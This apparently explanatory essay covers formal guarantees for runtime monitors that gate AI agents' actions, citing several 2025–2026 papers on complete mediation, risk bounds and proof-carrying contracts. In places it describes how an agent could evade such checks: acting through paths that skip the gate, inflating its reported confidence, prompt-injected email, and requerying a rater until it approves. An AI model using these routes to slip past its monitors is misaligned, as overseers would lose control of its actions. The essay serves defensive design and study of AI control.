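The actor must have no way around the monitor. If an actor bypasses the monitor on 1% of decisions and always acts unsafely when it does, the system takes unsafe actions at least 1% of the time, however good the monitor is. This condition is hard to meet for AI agents, which may be able to act through files, network connections and other programs. A rule in the agent's prompt doesn't meet it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that untrusted text in the same prompt can override such a rule.

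Security engineers call this condition complete mediation, and they usually support it with practical measures. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes several for a gate on agents' actions. A program can search the code for calls that skip the gate, but it will miss some kinds. A stronger measure is to have the operating system block a tool's connections to every network address except the gate's. *Governed MCP* (2026) tested the condition by listing 59 paths from agents to the underlying system, and found that 43 went through a check. The author then withdrew an earlier claim that 123 of 123 paths did.

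Nothing the actor supplies may weaken the check. A monitor can safely use an actor's suggestions to narrow the set of actions it admits, for example by considering only the routes the actor prefers. But if the monitor skips a test whenever the actor reports high confidence, an actor can get anything admitted by always reporting high confidence. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier, which removes one such influence, but the classifier must still read the proposed command, which the agent also wrote.

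Finally, the system needs a safe fallback. Wan and colleagues require evidence, prepared before the system runs, that the fallback works as long as every earlier admitted set was sound. They write η for the probability that this evidence is wrong.

An AI agent's usual fallback, refusing to act, doesn't always meet this condition. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that declines to steer as a car approaches an obstacle. In the paper's driving simulations, a monitor that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, but only because each run ended when the monitor refused. It didn't increase how often the car reached its destination. Pairing the same monitor with a separately trained recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor looked only one step ahead and often intervened too late.

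### The limit over a sequence of decisions

If these conditions hold, Wan and colleagues' limit for a run of *T* decisions is:

P(safety violation during the run) ≤ α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>T</sub> + η

Each α<sub>t</sub> is the highest possible probability of a setwise failure at decision *t*, whatever has happened before. Over 1,000 decisions, with each α<sub>t</sub> at 1 in a million and η at 1 in 10,000, the limit is 1.1 in 1,000. If each α<sub>t</sub> is 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 decisions, so it is useless.

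Unlike the result about admitted actions, this one holds in only one direction. Together with the other conditions, setwise soundness is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because an action can lack a safety guarantee and still cause no harm.

Engineers can avoid adding a new risk at every decision by estimating the system's state as a range, such as a range of wind speeds for each of the drone's routes. The monitor admits only actions that are safe for every state in the range, so it can admit an unsafe action only if the true state lies outside the range. If the probability of that happening at some point in the run is Γ, and the monitor applies its rule without random error, the limit is Γ + η.

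The range must cover all the uncertain quantities at once. If engineers calculate separate 95% ranges for 13 independent quantities, the probability that all 13 ranges contain the true values is only 51%. A correction that makes each range about 50% wider keeps this probability at 95% or more, even if the quantities are dependent. The monitor can admit fewer actions when the ranges are wider, so better sensors, which narrow them, let the actor do more under the same risk limit.

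Developers can then retrain the actor, replace it with another company's model or even swap it in the middle of a run without changing the limit, as long as the estimator, the admission rule and the fallback stay the same. A worse actor will trigger the fallback more often and finish fewer tasks.

The guarantee can still depend on the actor through the estimator. Engineers might calibrate the wind range on the current actor's flights and find that it is right 99.9% of the time. A new actor could fly the drone close to buildings, where the sensors are less accurate, and the range would be wrong more often. Γ must therefore hold for any sequence of actions. Engineers can ensure this if they know the largest possible sensor error, but not by calibrating a statistical range on one actor's behaviour.

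### When two states look alike

Improving a monitor's design can't always give it the information it needs. Suppose an AI agent proposes to pay an invoice into a new bank account because an email from the supplier's account gave new payment details. The monitor should allow the payment if the supplier sent the email and reject it if a fraudster sent it after hacking the supplier's email account, but the email is the same in both cases.

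Wan and colleagues show that any monitor in this position must satisfy:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

α is the probability of a setwise failure when the email is fraudulent, and β is the probability that the monitor rejects the payment when the email is genuine. The remaining term, δ, measures how different the two cases look to the monitor. It is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of anything the monitor could observe, so it is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

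The monitor admits the payment in the genuine case with probability at least 1 − β. Moving to the fraudulent case can lower that probability by at most δ, so it is still at least 1 − β − δ. The payment is unsafe in the fraudulent case, so α must be at least 1 − β − δ.

If the two cases look identical and the monitor admits 95% of genuine payments, it also admits at least 95% of fraudulent ones. If the monitor also has some weak evidence, such as the time the email arrived, δ might be 0.3, and it would still admit at least 65% of fraudulent payments. Keeping both error rates to 5% requires a δ of at least 0.9. For a measurement with bell-curve errors, the safe and unsafe states must then lie about 3.3 standard errors apart.

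No cleverer algorithm can escape this limit, but a designer can change the problem in several ways:

- The company can pay only into accounts that it has verified in person, so that the dangerous case never arises.
- The monitor can admit only actions that are safe in both cases, such as asking the supplier for an invoice by post.
- The fallback can take over, for example by having an employee phone the supplier on a known number.

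*Kairos* (2026) proposes a related approach for AI agents. A monitor that must immediately release or refuse an action often has to guess the user's intentions, so the system holds the action's outside effects and decides later whether to release them. The delay helps if it brings new evidence, such as a reply from a supplier. Without new evidence, the monitor still can't distinguish two cases that look the same.

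A companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), proves that a set of sensors can distinguish two states almost perfectly and still never support a safety guarantee. For example, a crane might be safe only if the combined effect of its load and the wind stays below a limit, but have a sensor only for the load. The sensor easily distinguishes a light load on a calm day from a heavy load on a windy one, but it can't guarantee that any lift is safe, because the wind could be too strong even when the load is light. Engineers who choose sensors because they separate a few test cases could therefore end up with a monitor that can never approve any action.

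The problem is worse if an attacker can alter the monitor's measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows that when enough measurements are corrupted, any monitor must give up either some safety or some availability.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Wan and colleagues' preprint is purely theoretical, and its details may change because it is marked as draft version 0.5. The central proof about admitted sets is short and easy to check. It is harder to tell whether a real system can satisfy the assumptions, particularly that somebody has already worked out which actions are safe in each state.

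Control engineers can often calculate the recoverable states of a drone or a chemical plant from a physical model and a list of limits. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a probabilistic version, in which a state is recoverable if some way of acting from it avoids failure with high probability over a fixed period.

An AI agent with a command line has no comparable list. The admitted set contains every command its monitor would allow, including commands no agent has yet written. One unsafe command in that set is enough for a setwise failure, so a learned monitor known to allow a particular destructive command has a setwise failure whenever that command is available, even if its average miss rate is 1%. Average miss rates help estimate how often a particular actor will cause harm, but they don't support a guarantee for every actor.

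Pandya and colleagues tried to learn the safe set instead. They trained a small language model on the outcomes of simulated drives to judge from a text description whether the car could still avoid a crash, and to steer it away from danger. With this model in control, 18.8% of runs failed, compared with 13.2% for a version that was given the car's true position and 59% to 77% for larger general-purpose models without the training. Used as a guardrail, the same model also improved the results of three actors without retraining. This is a large practical gain, but the model overestimated its own ability to recover, which is dangerous in a monitor that decides when to intervene. The method also needs a realistic simulator and a fixed definition of failure, and many agent tasks have neither.

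A more promising way to get a guarantee is to restrict the agent with formally stated rules. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach a mathematical proof to every tool call, showing that the call complies with an agreed contract. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. In the paper's example, an agent arranging a family's trip may spend at most €2,000, send a passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists, so the call can't run. Retrying doesn't help, because a sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof.

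The guarantee holds for any agent, even a hostile one, but it assumes that the agent has no other way to act and that the tools behave as their formal descriptions specify. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems by computer but leave open how often agents would find the proofs they need and how much useful work they would complete.

Some rules still depend on a learned judgement. In the travel example, a language model rates the hotels, and the system records each rating so that the agent can't ask again in the hope of a better one. But the agent can still ask about many hotels until the model overrates one. The contract treats the recorded rating as correct, so booking that hotel would satisfy the contract even if the hotel were terrible.

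The rules may also omit something the family cares about. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An agent could prove that every booking satisfies this contract even if the mismatched dates make the trip impossible. The researchers suggest using other AI agents to search for such gaps before anyone signs. The contract's quality would then depend on how well those agents anticipate what people want.
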